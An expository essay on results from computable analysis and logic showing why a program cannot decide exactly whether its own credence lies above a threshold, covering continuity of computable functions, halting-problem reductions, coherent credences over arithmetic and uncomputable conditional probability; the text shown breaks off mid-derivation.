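# Why an AI system cannot know its own credences exactly: results from computable analysis

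## What it would mean for a program to know its own credences

A credence is the probability that an agent assigns to a statement, from 0 if the agent rules it out to 1 if the agent is certain of it. Philosophers use credences to describe how people reason under uncertainty, and much software, from weather models to language models, computes real numbers that play the same role. Such software can be asked about its own credences as well as about the world. Results in computable analysis, the branch of mathematics that studies which operations on real numbers a program can carry out, show limits on how well any program can answer these questions. Some limits arise because a program handles real numbers only through approximations, and others arise from self-reference. Researchers in logic and AI have found several ways around them, all of which give up some exactness.

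A program that forecasts rain might work through an endless list of hypotheses about the weather, giving the first a weight of 1/2, the next 1/4, the next 1/8 and so on, so the weights add up to 1. Each hypothesis supplies a fraction as its probability of rain tomorrow. The program's credence in "it will rain tomorrow" is the weighted average of these fractions. The program can never finish computing this average, but after k hypotheses the remaining ones have a total weight of only 2^-k. If it adds half of that remaining weight to its sum so far, its estimate will be wrong by at most half of 2^-k.

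Now someone asks the program: "Is your credence above 1/2?"

Often the answer comes quickly. If the first two hypotheses put the probability of rain at 0.9 and 0.8, they contribute 0.45 and 0.2, and the remaining hypotheses can only add to that total of 0.65, so the answer is yes. But suppose the first thousand hypotheses all put the probability at exactly 1/2. The program's estimate stays at 1/2 throughout, and those hypotheses aren't enough to determine the answer. If all the later ones also give 1/2, the credence is exactly 1/2 and the answer is no. If hypothesis number 1,001 gives 0.6 and all the later ones give 1/2, the credence exceeds 1/2 by a tenth of 2^-1001 and the answer is yes.

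The question is about threshold statements, which are statements that a credence is above, below or exactly at a given number. Two examples are "My credence in rain is above 1/2" and "My credence in rain is exactly 3/4".

People probably don't have credences precise enough for such statements to be true or false. Lopez-Wild, in *Computable Bayesian Epistemology*, asks what reason anyone could have for putting the chance of rain at 63.45% rather than 60%. The rain program's code and list of hypotheses, however, do determine an exact number, whether or not anyone can find out what it is.

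### Programs, names and computable numbers

A program here is a finite list of instructions for a computer that never runs out of time or memory. This assumption makes the limits stronger, because if no program can do something under these conditions, no faster machine can do it either. Lopez-Wild recommends this setting for studying rational belief, as a middle way between theories of perfectly ideal reasoners and theories fitted to the memory and speed of a particular mind. Lopez-Wild holds that a standard no program could meet does not bind real agents. If that is right, an agent is not irrational for lacking self-knowledge that no program could have.

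The best-known limit on programs comes from the halting problem, which is to tell whether a given program will eventually stop. Consider a program that goes through the even numbers from 4 upwards and stops at the first one that is not the sum of two primes. It stops if and only if Goldbach's conjecture is false, so anyone who could always predict halting could settle the conjecture. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program gives the correct answer for every program. Particular cases can still be easy, and *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) shows that a program can learn to make good predictions about large classes of them.

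A program can store a fraction such as 1/3 in a finite space, but a number such as π has digits that never end or repeat. Computable analysis therefore gives a program each real number as a name, which is an endless list of fractions whose k-th entry is within 2^-k of the number. For example, one name of 1/3 begins 3/10, 33/100, 333/1000, 3333/10000, 33333/100000.

| k | Permitted error | Entry | Actual error |
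|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/6 |
| 2 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/12 |
| 3 | 1/8 | 3/8 | 1/24 |
| 4 | 1/16 | 5/16 | 1/48 |
| 5 | 1/32 | 11/32 | 1/96 |

Every number has many names. For example, the list 1/3, 1/3, 1/3, ... is another name of 1/3. The rain program's successive estimates form a name of its credence in rain. At any moment, a program has read only finitely many entries of a name, and those entries are consistent with a range of numbers. The five entries in the table fit every number from 5/16 to 3/8, so they show that the number is below 1/2 but not that it is 1/3.

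A real number is computable if some program prints a name of it. All fractions are computable, and so is π, because known methods approximate it as closely as we like with a known bound on the error. Most real numbers are not computable, because all programs can be put in a single numbered list and there are too many real numbers for any such list.

### Three meanings of exact self-knowledge

In the weakest sense, a program knows its credence exactly if it can print the credence to any precision a user requests. To give the credence in rain to within 1/1000, the rain program needs nine hypotheses, since half of 2^-9 is 1/1024. For a million correct binary places, it needs about a million hypotheses. A program can do this for any computable credence, because this is all that the definition of a computable number requires. *Singular Linear Differential-Algebraic Equations with Constant Coefficients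 Necessarily Admit Non-Computable Solutions* (2026) states the definition in terms of a machine that receives a whole number M and returns a fraction within 2^-M of the target.

An agent usually has credences in many statements, and a single program must then handle all of them, taking both the statement and the precision as input. Some assignments of credences obey all the laws of probability but have no such program, so an agent with those credences cannot know them even in this modest sense.

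A stronger demand is that the program answer every threshold question about its credence correctly, always stopping with a yes or a no. While the rain program's estimates stay at 1/2, it cannot safely answer yes or no. No program gets every such comparison right for every number it receives as a name.

The words "every number" matter because, for any single computable credence, some program answers all questions about fractional thresholds correctly. If the credence is not a fraction, the program can wait until the approximations settle on one side of the user's threshold, as they eventually must. If the credence is a fraction, say 1/2, a program with "1/2" written into it can compare the two directly. But there is no general method for finding the right program from the name. Someone who has only the name does not know whether to wait or to write in a fraction, or which fraction to use.

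Avigad and Brattka's survey *Computability and analysis* (2012) describes the same gap for digits. Every computable number has a program that prints its binary digits, but no single program turns every name into digits. In their example, a list begins 1/2, 1/2, 1/2, ..., and even the first digit remains undetermined because a later entry may fall just below or just above 1/2. This is why the theory uses names instead of decimal or binary expansions.

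Real software stores a credence as a finite string of bits, and comparing that string with 1/2 takes a single instruction. The rain program can make this comparison if it stops after fifty hypotheses and uses the result as its credence. But it has then changed its credence to a different number, and the average over all the hypotheses may lie on the other side of 1/2.

Exact self-knowledge can also mean that whenever a statement about the agent's credences is true, the agent is certain of it, assigning it credence 1. This definition concerns what the agent believes, while the previous one concerned what a program prints in reply to a question, and either can hold without the other. Garrabrant and colleagues consider a reasoner that assigns credences to mathematical sentences, some of which describe the reasoner itself. One such sentence is that the reasoner's credence in a certain claim,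 on a certain day, is above 0.7. The reasoner's credence in the claim might be 0.8 on that day while its credence in the sentence is low, because it has not yet worked out that the sentence refers to that number.

More time to compute would remove that kind of ignorance, but the agent still could not be completely certain about itself. It also assigns credences to statements about its own credences, so adopting a view about such a statement can change the facts the statement describes. For example, the agent cannot be certain of the truth about the sentence "The agent's credence in this sentence is below 1/2", because certainty either way would make it wrong. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of problems for agents that are part of the world they reason about, compares this to mapping a road while the construction crew reads the map and builds the road to prove it wrong.

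*Axioms for typefree subjective probability* (2022) starts from a minimal theory in which probability statements can apply to one another. It then adds the seemingly harmless principle that an agent who is certain of something is also certain of being certain, and derives a contradiction. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013) points out that although no expressive language can define truth for its own sentences, a language can contain a symbol for its own "subjective probability". The contradictions come from requiring that symbol to describe its own values exactly, not from including it in the language.

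Philosophers also disagree about whether an agent ought to have this certainty. Jaakko Hintikka proposed in 1962 that anyone who knows something should know that they know it. Garrabrant and colleagues list this idea among the features people have wanted in a good reasoner, but doubt that it is clearly desirable, because some knowledge may be implicit and it is hard to say where the levels of knowing that one knows should end. A common argument for the idea is that a person who is mistaken about their own beliefs will accept bets that lose money whatever happens. Roush (2016), in *Knowledge of Our Own Beliefs*, replies that even gross mistakes of this kind need not lead to a sure loss if the person connects their beliefs about their beliefs to the beliefs themselves in the right way.

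### Why an agent needs threshold statements

An agent that acts in the world it reasons about cannot avoid all this by ignoring its own credences, because it needs to predict its own future behaviour. It also cannot carry a complete model of itself, since, as *Embedded Agency* observes, the model would have to be as big as the whole agent. It has to rely on particular statements about itself, and many rules for choosing depend on a threshold.

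One such rule comes from a puzzle in the same survey. An agent may take either a $5 bill or a $10 bill and cares only about money. A standard method values each action by the average outcome given that the agent takes it, which requires dividing by the action's probability. If the agent already knows that it will take the $10, the probability of taking the $5 is zero and the division fails. One remedy is to make the agent do something else whenever it becomes too sure of its next action. For example, the rule might make it take the $5 if its credence in "I will take the $10" is above 0.99. To predict what it will do, the agent must then find out whether that credence is above 0.99, but the credence is itself the prediction. The remedy also has a drawback, because an action may have different consequences when it is unpredictable than when the agent takes it as a matter of course.

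Planning also requires an agent to decide how far to trust its later judgement. The philosopher Bas van Fraassen proposed a strict rule in 1984 under the name Reflection. Suppose the rain program will run again at dawn with new data. On the supposition that its credence at dawn will be exactly 0.7, its credence tonight should be 0.7 as well:

P_tonight(rain | P_dawn(rain) = 0.7) = 0.7.

The supposition is that a later credence is exactly at a given threshold. The rule is contested, and *The Theory of Fallible Probability and The Dynamics of Degrees of Belief* (2008) aims to prove it false.

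*Deference Done Better* (Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues, 2021) sets a weaker requirement, on which deferring to someone means preferring to make any decision with that person's opinions rather than one's own. In *local trust*, a blog post based on the paper, a listener who learns that the other person's estimate is at least t moves to an estimate of at least t, and likewise for "at most". The post's example is a forecaster, Alice, whose credence in rain is always 0, 25, 75 or 100%. A listener who starts at 40% moves to 75% on learning that Alice is at 75% or higher, but only to 70% on learning that she is at exactly 75%, because she is slightly overconfident at that level. The first figure is higher because it includes the cases in which she is certain, and right. The listener does well to let Alice decide about the umbrella, even though the listener doesn't simply copy her credence. If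 Alice is the program at dawn and the listener is the program tonight, the example describes an agent that trusts its later self while expecting that self to be a little overconfident.

The simplest use of a threshold is deciding when to abstain. Suppose the rain program earns one point for announcing rain correctly, loses one point for announcing it wrongly, and gets nothing for silence. If its credence in rain is p, its expected score for announcing rain is p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1, which is positive exactly when p is above 1/2. If a false alarm loses nine points instead of one, the threshold is 0.9. To follow the one-point rule exactly, the program has to determine whether its credence is above 1/2, even when it ends up staying silent.

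## Why no program can always tell which side of a threshold a number lies on

To follow the one-point rule for announcing rain, a program needs a tester, which is a routine that takes the name of a number and stops with "yes" if the number is above 1/2 and "no" otherwise. No tester works for every name. Banning statements about the agent itself would not change that, because the difficulty comes from how a program receives a real number.

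Suppose such a tester exists and we give it the name 1/2, 1/2, 1/2, ... The number is 1/2, so the tester should stop and answer "no". It can read only finitely many entries before it stops, say twenty. The number 1/2 + 2^-20 is about a millionth above 1/2, and one of its names lists 1/2 twenty times and then the number itself from entry 21 onwards. This is a valid name because the first twenty entries are each off by only 2^-20. A program that reads the same entries does the same thing, so the tester wrongly answers "no" again.

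If the tester had answered "yes", it would have been wrong about 1/2, and also about 1/2 − 2^-20, which has a name with the same beginning. Reading a million entries first only moves the error to numbers closer to 1/2. A tester that keeps reading for as long as the entries are 1/2 makes no mistakes, but it never answers for 1/2. Asking whether the number is at least 1/2 doesn't help either, because the right answer for 1/2 is then "yes", and the tester goes wrong just below 1/2 instead of just above it.

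### Computable functions have no jumps

This failure follows from the theorem that every computable function on the real numbers is continuous. A function is continuous if, at every point, a small enough change in the input changes the output by as little as one likes. Squaring is an example of a computable function. To give x² to within 2^-n for x between 0 and 1, a program can read entry n + 1 of the name of x, a fraction q between 0 and 1, and print q². The error is |q + x| · |q − x|, which is at most 2 · 2^-(n+1) = 2^-n.

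Braverman's *On the Complexity of Real Functions* gives a short proof of the theorem. Suppose a program computes a function f. Any number x has a name that is twice as accurate as required, with its k-th entry within 2^-(k+1) of x. When the program is run on this name to compute f(x) to within 2^-n, it prints a fraction q after finitely many steps, so it reads no further than some entry m.

Now take any number y within 2^-(m+1) of x. For every k up to m, the distance from the k-th entry to y is at most

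2^-(k+1) + 2^-(m+1) ≤ 2^-(k+1) + 2^-(k+1) = 2^-k.

The first m entries are therefore also the beginning of a name of y. When the program reads that name, it prints the same q, and q must be within 2^-n of f(y). Since f(x) and f(y) are both within 2^-n of q, they differ by at most 2 · 2^-n. We can make n as large as we like, so f is continuous at x.

Avigad and Brattka find this observation in a paper by Émile Borel from around 1912, more than twenty years before Turing precisely defined what a program is.

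A tester for "above 1/2" would compute the function that equals 1 above 1/2 and 0 everywhere else. This function jumps at 1/2, so no program computes it. The same reasoning shows that if a yes/no test on the numbers from 0 to 1 stops on every name and gives the same answer for all names of the same number, it must give the same answer for every number. Suppose such a test gave different answers for two numbers. By the argument above, each of the two shares its answer with all numbers close enough to it, including some fractions, so there are two fractions with different answers. The fraction halfway between them has a different answer from at least one of them, so we can keep the half between that one and the midpoint, and repeat. The halves close in on a single number z, and there are fractions with opposite answers as close to z as we like. But z also has to share its answer with every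 number close enough to it, which is a contradiction.

The halving procedure is itself a program that prints a name of z, so z is computable. Given any test that answers differently for two fractions, the procedure constructs a computable number on which the test either runs forever or gives different answers for different names of that number. The problem remains even if all the agent's credences are computable.

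Boche, Fojtik and colleagues (2024), in *Computability of Classification and Deep Learning*, draw the same conclusion for AI classifiers, which sort inputs such as images into a fixed number of classes. If the possible inputs form a region without gaps, such as all the points inside a square, a program can reproduce the correct classification exactly only when every input belongs to the same class. The problem disappears when a gap separates the classes. In their example, one class contains the numbers between 0 and 1 and the other those between 2 and 3, so a program only has to check whether the input is smaller or larger than 1.5. For neural network classifiers, they trace the problem to the last step, where the network's continuous scores are turned into a class and the output jumps. A program may well be able to approximate the scores themselves.

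### One answer for each number, but no method for all

The argument so far treats the name as a list that arrives from outside. An agent usually has more information, since it has the program that computes its credence. A second proof, based on the halting problem, covers this case too.

Each program M determines a number x_M, which is 1/2 + 2^-n if M stops at step n and 1/2 if M never stops. Another program can print a name of x_M without determining whether M ever stops. To print the k-th entry, it runs M for k steps. If M stops at step n during that run, the entry is 1/2 + 2^-n, which is exactly x_M. Otherwise the entry is 1/2, and the error is less than 2^-k because M can stop only at a later step.

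The number x_M is above 1/2 exactly when M stops. A tester that handled all these numbers would therefore solve the halting problem, which no program can do.

Credences of this kind are easy to produce. Suppose the rain program's hypothesis j gives rain a probability of 1 if M stops at exactly step j, and 1/2 otherwise. The program can still compute each hypothesis's fraction in finite time. The credence in rain is 1/2 if M never stops, and 1/2 + 2^-(n+1) if M stops at step n.

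For each M, one of two very short programs, "print yes" or "print no", gives the right answer. But an agent with many credences needs one method for all of them. Suppose an agent considers an endless row of coins, one for each program M, and its credence that coin M will land heads is x_M. These credences are coherent, because separate coins can have any biases. One program can print every credence to any precision, but no program can answer, for every coin, whether the agent's credence in heads is above 1/2. A program could contain a correct table of answers for the first thousand coins, although there is no general procedure for compiling such tables, but it could not contain the endless table needed for the whole row.

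As Avigad and Brattka describe, the logician Andrzej Mostowski proved that for some infinite lists of numbers, one program can approximate every number on the list, but no program can compare every number on it with every fraction.

Reading the code gives no advantage to a tester that must handle every program that prints a name, even though anyone can see that the program "print 1/2 forever" gives the number 1/2. *On the information carried by programs about the objects they compute* (Hoyrup and Rojas, 2014) discusses a classical theorem by Kreisel, Lacombe, Shoenfield and Ceitin, which says that a machine deciding a property from a program can do no better than run the program and look at its output. Code can help with the weaker task of confirming a property when it holds. Hoyrup and Rojas show that, in a wide range of cases, the only extra information a machine can use is an upper bound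 on the length of the shortest program that prints a name of the object.

The two proofs point to different obstacles, and a device that answers every question about halting would remove only one of them. An agent with this device and the code for its own credence could ask whether a search for an entry that proves "above 1/2" would ever succeed, and the answer would tell it whether its credence is above 1/2. The device doesn't help if the entries depend on something outside the agent, such as an endless series of instrument readings, because the tester must still answer after finitely many of them. Ziegler makes the general point in *Real Hypercomputation and Continuity* that computable functions remain continuous whatever device of this sort a program consults, because the proof of continuity depends only on how much of the input the program has read.

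### What a program can still determine

If a number is above a threshold t, a program can always confirm this. It reads the entries in order and stops at the first k for which the entry minus 2^-k is greater than t. The number is at least the entry minus 2^-k, so the program stops only if the number is above t. If the number exceeds t by d, the program stops no later than the first k for which 2^-k is less than d/2. For a threshold of 1/2, five entries are enough for a credence of 0.6, eleven for 0.501, and twenty-one for a credence that exceeds 1/2 by a millionth. If the credence is 1/2 or lower, the program runs forever.

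Properties that a program can confirm in this way are called semidecidable. "Below t" is semidecidable by the same method. "Exactly t" is not, because a program that confirmed "exactly 1/2" would do so after reading finitely many entries, and those entries would also fit numbers slightly above and below 1/2. For the same reason, no program can confirm "at most 1/2" in every case where it holds. *A topological view on algebraic computation models* (Neumann and Pauly, 2016) uses two kinds of truth value to distinguish these cases. The first is an ordinary yes or no, and the second is a signal that may eventually come on, so a signal that is still off does not mean "no". A program can combine two such signals with "and" or "or", but it cannot compute "not", because that would require confirming that a signal will stay off forever.

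If someone guarantees that the number is not exactly 1/2, the program can run the searches for "above" and "below" side by side, and one of them will succeed. H. Gordon Rice proved in 1954 that order is decidable for unequal computable numbers, while equality is not. *Semantics, Specification Logic, and Hoare Logic of Exact Real Computation* (2016)

One formal account of exact real-number programs defines the comparison x > y to have the value 1 when x is larger, 0 when y is larger, and no value when they are equal.

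If a program always answers but is sometimes wrong, no second program can flag exactly the wrong answers. If one could, reversing every flagged answer would give a test that is always right, which is impossible. Boche and colleagues prove a more general result and connect it to the hope that autonomous systems will recognise the tasks they cannot solve and ask a human for help. They conclude that for problems no program solves exactly, no program can flag all the failures. A program can still confirm that an answer is right when the number lies clearly to one side of the threshold, but in other cases it may never respond.

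A program can also always answer correctly if the two possible answers overlap. Choose two thresholds a and b, with a below b, and let the program return either "above a" or "below b". Every number satisfies at least one of these, and numbers between a and b satisfy both. The program reads the kth entry, with k large enough that 2^-k is less than half the distance from a to b. If the entry is at or above the midpoint of a and b, the program returns "above a". Otherwise it returns "below b".

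With a = 0.49 and b = 0.51, half the distance between the thresholds is 0.01. Entry 7 is accurate enough, because its error is at most 2^-7, or about 0.0078. If that entry is 0.5 or more, the number is at least 0.4922, so "above 0.49" is true. If the entry is less than 0.5, the number is less than 0.5079, so "below 0.51" is true. Entry 6 is not always enough, because an entry of 0.5 would fit every number from about 0.484 to 0.516. With thresholds of 0.4999 and 0.5001, the band is 100 times narrower and the program needs only entry 14, but the band must always have some width.

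The program's answer can depend on the name as well as the number. Suppose the credence is 0.498. If the seventh entry in its name is 0.502, the program returns "above 0.49", and if the seventh entry is 0.494, it returns "below 0.51". Both answers are true. No program can avoid this, because an answer that depended only on the number would have to be the same for all numbers from 0 to 1, yet only "below 0.51" is true of 0 and only "above 0.49" is true of 1. An agent that always computes its credence in the same way will get the same answer each time. But if it computes its credence in rain once directly, and once by adding its credences in "rain with wind" and "rain without wind", it may get two different answers.

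Tavana and Weihrauch (2011), in *Turing Machines on Represented Sets, a Model of Computation for Analysis*, treat such tasks as functions with several acceptable results for the same input. A computation produces one of them, and often there is no method for selecting a particular one. Braverman uses the same idea to define when a computer can draw a shape. A pixel must be black if the shape touches it, white if the shape is far enough away, and either colour in between. For a decision such as whether to announce rain, an arbitrary choice within a narrow band around the threshold does little harm, because both options are worth almost the same there.

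Accepting any answer in the awkward cases does not always make a problem computable, though. An agent's credence in A on the supposition that B is its credence in "A and B" divided by its credence in B. The usual method of division first searches for proof that the divisor is not zero, and if the divisor is zero, the search never ends. *Dividing by zero* (Kihara and Pauly, 2016) studies a more lenient version, which accepts any number from 0 to 1 when both credences are zero, but this version is still not computable. If a program could compute it, we could give the program the name 0, 0, 0, ... for both credences and request the quotient to within 1/4. The program would print some fraction after reading m entries of each name. Those entries also fit a credence in B of 2^-m and a credence in "A and B" of either 0 or 2^-m. The correct quotient would be 0 in one case and 1 in the other, and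 no fraction is within 1/4 of both.

### Whether the encoding is to blame

This assumes that a program receives a number as a name. Someone might object that the limit comes from this encoding, and that an agent could store its credences in a form that makes comparison easy.

Exact fractions are such a form. To compare 3/7 with 5/12, a program multiplies crosswise and compares 36 with 35. But many credences are not fractions. If storms arrive at random at an average rate of one a week, the probability of a week without storms is e^-1, or about 0.368, and no fraction equals e^-1 exactly. The rain program's average over infinitely many hypotheses need not be a fraction either, although every hypothesis supplies one. An agent restricted to fractions therefore cannot represent the results of many limits and exponentials.

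A program could round the results to a fixed grid, as the floating-point arithmetic in language models does. Boche and colleagues point out that every classification on a finite grid is computable, because a program can contain a table of all the answers. But rounding a number to the nearest hundredth requires knowing, for instance, whether it is above or below 0.495, so rounding has the same threshold problem. Boche and colleagues also prove that when the original problem is not computable, no program can determine in general for which inputs the rounded version matches it.

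Another candidate is to represent each credence below 1 by its binary digits, banning expansions that end in 1s forever. The first digit then shows whether the credence is at least 1/2, but addition is no longer computable. Suppose an agent's credence is 1/3 in rain (0.010101... in binary) and 1/6 in snow (0.0010101...), and it is certain that they won't both happen. Its credence in "rain or snow" is the sum, 1/2. To print the first digit of the sum, a program must determine whether the sum is at least 1/2. However many digits it has read, a later digit of either number could still break the pattern and push the sum slightly above or below 1/2, so the program can never safely print the first digit.

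Turing defined computable numbers by their digits in 1936 and changed the definition in a correction the following year. According to Avigad and Brattka, his new definition located a number with overlapping intervals, an idea he credited to the mathematician L. E. J. Brouwer. They also report a theorem by Peter Hertling that answers much of the objection. A program can translate between any two encodings that make all the basic operations on the real numbers computable, and names are one such encoding. Any encoding that makes thresholds decidable must therefore give up something else that an agent needs to calculate with its credences.

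Encodings that carry less information do not help either. Ziegler considers lists of fractions that converge to the number with no bound on the error at any stage. Surprisingly, Brattka and Hertling showed that computable functions are still continuous when both input and output take this form. Lists that approach the number only from below do allow a jump, because a program can print 0 until some entry exceeds 1/2, and 1 from then on. But the output also approaches the answer only from below. Whether the number exceeds 1/2 is therefore still only semidecidable, since a reader who has seen a thousand zeros cannot tell whether a 1 will follow.

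A more radical reply is to change the model of computation. In the model of Lenore Blum, Michael Shub and Stephen Smale, known as the BSS model, a machine stores each real number in full and compares any two exactly in one step. Ziegler and Koolen (2008) note in *Kolmogorov Complexity Theory over the Reals* that its advocates present it as an idealised version of fixed-precision floating-point computation. *Numerical Algorithmic Science and Engineering within Computer Science* (2019) quotes the computer scientist Joseph Traub, who recommended a model of this type to physicists as the more appropriate one for scientific work. The model is useful because it lets mathematicians count an algorithm's steps without worrying about rounding errors.

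However, the model does not solve the threshold problem, because it assumes by definition that its machines can tell whether a number is above 1/2. Braverman and Cook, in *Computing over the Reals*, argue that the model also fits computing practice badly in other ways. Its machines cannot compute e^x, which any pocket calculator approximates, because in finitely many steps they can only add, subtract, multiply and divide. Braverman adds that the model counts every constant function as computable, even when the constant is a number whose digits would solve the halting problem. *Real-number Computability from the Perspective of Computer Assisted Proofs in Analysis* (2017), a comparison of such models, treats the exclusion of functions like e^x as a matter of definition that an extended model can fix. Braverman and Cook, however, suggest that a good general extension is hard to formulate.

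Neumann and Pauly measure how much uncomputable power exact comparisons add. They imagine a helper that receives a running list of whole numbers that are ruled out, and returns one that will never appear on the list. No program can do this in general, since a number that has survived so far may be ruled out next. An ordinary program with a single call to the helper can compute everything a BSS machine can, and some BSS computations need the helper's full strength. To test whether a number is above 1/2, the program uses 0 to stand for "not above 1/2" and each larger number k to stand for "entry k proves that the number is above 1/2". It rules out 0 as soon as some entry gives such a proof, and rules out every k whose entry does not. Any number the helper then returns gives the right answer.

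Even a BSS machine would not solve this problem for the rain program. It can compare two numbers only once it has both, and the average over infinitely many hypotheses is not, in general, the result of finitely many additions and multiplications. Unless someone builds the exact credence into the machine as a constant, it can compare only the partial sums with 1/2, as an ordinary program does.

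## Credences that cannot be computed even approximately

The rain program can print its credence to any precision, even when it cannot compare the credence with 1/2. The same holds for any agent whose credences come from a program. But an agent may have principles about what its credences should be, such as obeying the laws of probability or updating correctly on evidence. Some of these principles require credences that no program can approximate, so the agent cannot find out even roughly what it should believe.

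### Coherent credences about arithmetic

Consider an agent with a credence in every sentence of arithmetic, from "7 is prime" to Goldbach's conjecture. Its background theory is Peano arithmetic, the standard list of axioms for the whole numbers. Some sentences have a proof from these axioms, some have a refutation (a proof of their negation), and some have neither. *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty and The Benford Test* (2015) calls an assignment P of credences coherent if it meets three conditions:

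- P(A) = 1 whenever A has a proof.
- P(A) = 0 whenever A has a refutation.
- P(A) = P(A and B) + P(A and not B) for all sentences A and B.

Suppose a program could print a name of P(A) for every sentence A. We could then sort all sentences into two piles by reading each sentence's name until its entries rule out either 0 or 1 as the value of P(A). This takes at most two entries, because the second is within 1/4 of P(A) and no fraction is within 1/4 of both 0 and 1. If the entries rule out 0, the sentence goes in the left pile, and otherwise it goes in the right. Every provable sentence ends up on the left and every refutable sentence on the right, while the remaining sentences may end up in either pile.

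No program can sort sentences this way. If one could, we could write a program D that uses a standard technique to access its own code and form the sentence "D stops and prints 1". D then runs the sorting program on this sentence and prints 0 if the sentence goes left or 1 if it goes right. Either way D stops, and Peano arithmetic can prove the result of any computation that stops, because the proof only has to list the steps. So if the sentence went left, it has a refutation and belonged on the right, and if it went right, it has a proof and belonged on the left.

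Open Logic Project's *Sentences Provable and Refutable in Q are Computably Inseparable* gives a related proof for Q, a much weaker theory of arithmetic. D can also be constructed mechanically, so a program can take any proposed sorting program and produce a sentence on which the sorting program fails. Logicians call a pair of sets with this property effectively inseparable, and *Effective inseparability and some applications in meta-mathematics* (2022) gives the provable and refutable sentences of Peano arithmetic as an example.

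The argument works for any guaranteed error below 1/2. For example, no program can approximate coherent credences to within 0.49 for every sentence, although a program that always prints 1/2 is never off by more than 0.5. This is a stronger failure than in the example of the endless row of coins, where a program could approximate the credences and only the comparison with 1/2 failed.

One reason some credences cannot be computed even approximately is that a coherent agent must be certain of the output of every program that stops, however long the program takes (Garrabrant, Fallenstein and colleagues, *Inductive Coherence*, 2016). Philosophers call this requirement logical omniscience, and Garrabrant and colleagues trace objections to it back at least to I. J. Good in 1950.

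Relaxing omniscience does not always make credences possible to approximate. The forum post *Thinking About Filtered Evidence Is (Very!) Hard* considers a listener whose beliefs need only be minimally consistent. It is enough, for example, that its credences in a sentence and its negation never add up to more than 1. Suppose the listener is sure that a speaker is honest, and gives some credence to the hypothesis that the speaker is reciting the provable sentences of Peano arithmetic in a certain order. After enough remarks that fit, its credence in this hypothesis may reach 0.6. Its credence that the billionth remark will be the billionth sentence on the list is then at least 0.6, and since it trusts the speaker, so is its credence in that sentence. The same holds for every sentence on the list, so provable sentences get at least 0.6 and refutable ones at most 0.4. A program that approximated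 these credences closely enough could again separate provable sentences from refutable ones, which no program can do.

### Credences that arithmetic cannot define

Other principles put an agent's credences even further out of reach. Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel (2026), in *At the Edge of Putnam's Program*, start from two demands that the philosopher Hilary Putnam made of an inductive logic, a system that assigns probabilities to sentences. Its language should be rich enough for scientific hypotheses, and its probabilities should be accessible, ideally computable. In a well-known framework by Haim Gaifman and Marc Snir, the agent is certain of every truth of arithmetic, not just the provable ones, and its credences in incompatible sentences add up. The framework also includes the Gaifman condition:

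P(some number has property F) = the limit, as n grows, of P(at least one of 0, 1, ..., n has F).

Mercier and colleagues show that no formula of arithmetic can define such credences. This is a stronger result than uncomputability, since formulas can define many things that no program can compute, such as the set of programs that halt. In this framework, the arithmetical sentences with credence 1 are exactly the true ones, so a formula that defined the credences would give us a formula that defined arithmetical truth. Alfred Tarski proved that no such formula exists.

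The problem remains if the agent has to be certain only of provable sentences but keeps the Gaifman condition. Suppose Goldbach's conjecture is true. A calculation then proves it for each particular even number, so for every n, the agent has credence 0 that the first n even numbers include a counterexample. By the Gaifman condition, its credence that any counterexample exists is also 0, so it is certain of the conjecture. If the conjecture is false, some calculation refutes it, and the agent's credence in it is 0. Mercier and colleagues extend this reasoning step by step to more complicated sentences and find that the agent's credences about arithmetic always match the truth.

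The Gaifman condition is hard to give up by itself. If 0, 1, 2 and so on are all the numbers there are, "some number has F" just means that 0 has F, or 1 has F, and so on. Mercier and colleagues prove that the condition follows once every possibility the agent considers contains exactly these numbers. To avoid the condition, the agent must allow for possibilities in which the axioms hold but there are additional, "nonstandard" numbers. Gaifman and Snir had suggested a different solution, requiring a definition only for credences in simple empirical sentences without "all" or "some". Mercier and colleagues object that this leaves out the sentences for which the language needed arithmetic.

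Their own weaker framework keeps only coherence in the sense above. Some coherent credences are limit-computable, meaning that a program can make a series of guesses at each credence that converges to the right value, though nothing indicates when the guesses are close. To construct such credences, we go through all sentences in a fixed order and accept each one unless the axioms and the sentences accepted so far refute it, in which case we accept its negation. Accepted sentences get credence 1 and all others get 0. A program cannot tell in general whether a refutation exists, but it can assume there is none and revise its answer if it finds one. Its answer for each sentence eventually stops changing. To get credences between 0 and 1, Mercier and colleagues average several such assignments that start from different assumed observations.

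They also prove that coherent credences cannot be any more accessible than this. An algorithm cannot even produce lower bounds that rise towards each credence. A lower bound on the credence in "not A" gives an upper bound on the credence in A, so lower bounds for all sentences would be enough to approximate every credence.

Mercier and colleagues consider limit-computable credences useless for finite agents, because the agent never knows how far its current guess is from the final value, or whether it is too high or too low. Statisticians also rely on results about limits, but they usually know something about how fast their estimates converge. Others value limit-computable credences more highly, partly because some of them are accurate about their own values on open intervals.

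An agent may have to choose between attractive properties even in the limit. Will Sawin and Abram Demski proved one such result in a 2013 report, which the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) released in 2014. Suppose a program's credences converge, and it becomes certain in the limit of every true statement of the form "every number passes this check", such as Goldbach's conjecture, if it is true. If its credences also have some plausible coherence properties, its limiting credences in some short true statements of the form "for every number there is another that passes this check with it" must be arbitrarily low.

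### Updating on an exact measurement

An agent could leave arithmetic aside and start with credences that a program can approximate, but it would still have to update them on evidence. If the evidence had a positive credence beforehand, a program can compute the updated credence by division. An exact measurement, such as a temperature with all its decimal places, usually had a credence of zero, and division by zero is undefined. Statisticians then define the updated credence another way, often as a limit over smaller and smaller intervals around the measured value.

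Ackerman, Freer and Roy (2010) prove in *On the Computability of Conditional Probability* that conditioning can be uncomputable. They construct two random quantities with a computable joint distribution, but no program can compute the distribution of one given the other.

The construction first chooses a whole number N at random. The number 0 has probability 4/5, and each later number is one fifth as likely as the one before. A fair coin then determines each binary digit of a number X between 0 and 1, except that if program number N stops at step k, digit k is 0 with probability 2/3. A program can still generate X, because it only needs to run program N for k steps to write digit k.

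Now suppose we observe that X is exactly 1/3, which is 0.010101... in binary. By Bayes' rule, the updated credence that N = n is proportional to 5^-n times a factor f_n. This factor is 1 if program n never stops, 4/3 if it stops at a step where X has the digit 0, and 2/3 if it stops at a step where X has the digit 1. If we number the programs so that program 0 never stops, then

f_n = 5^n · P(N = n | X = 1/3) / P(N = 0 | X = 1/3).

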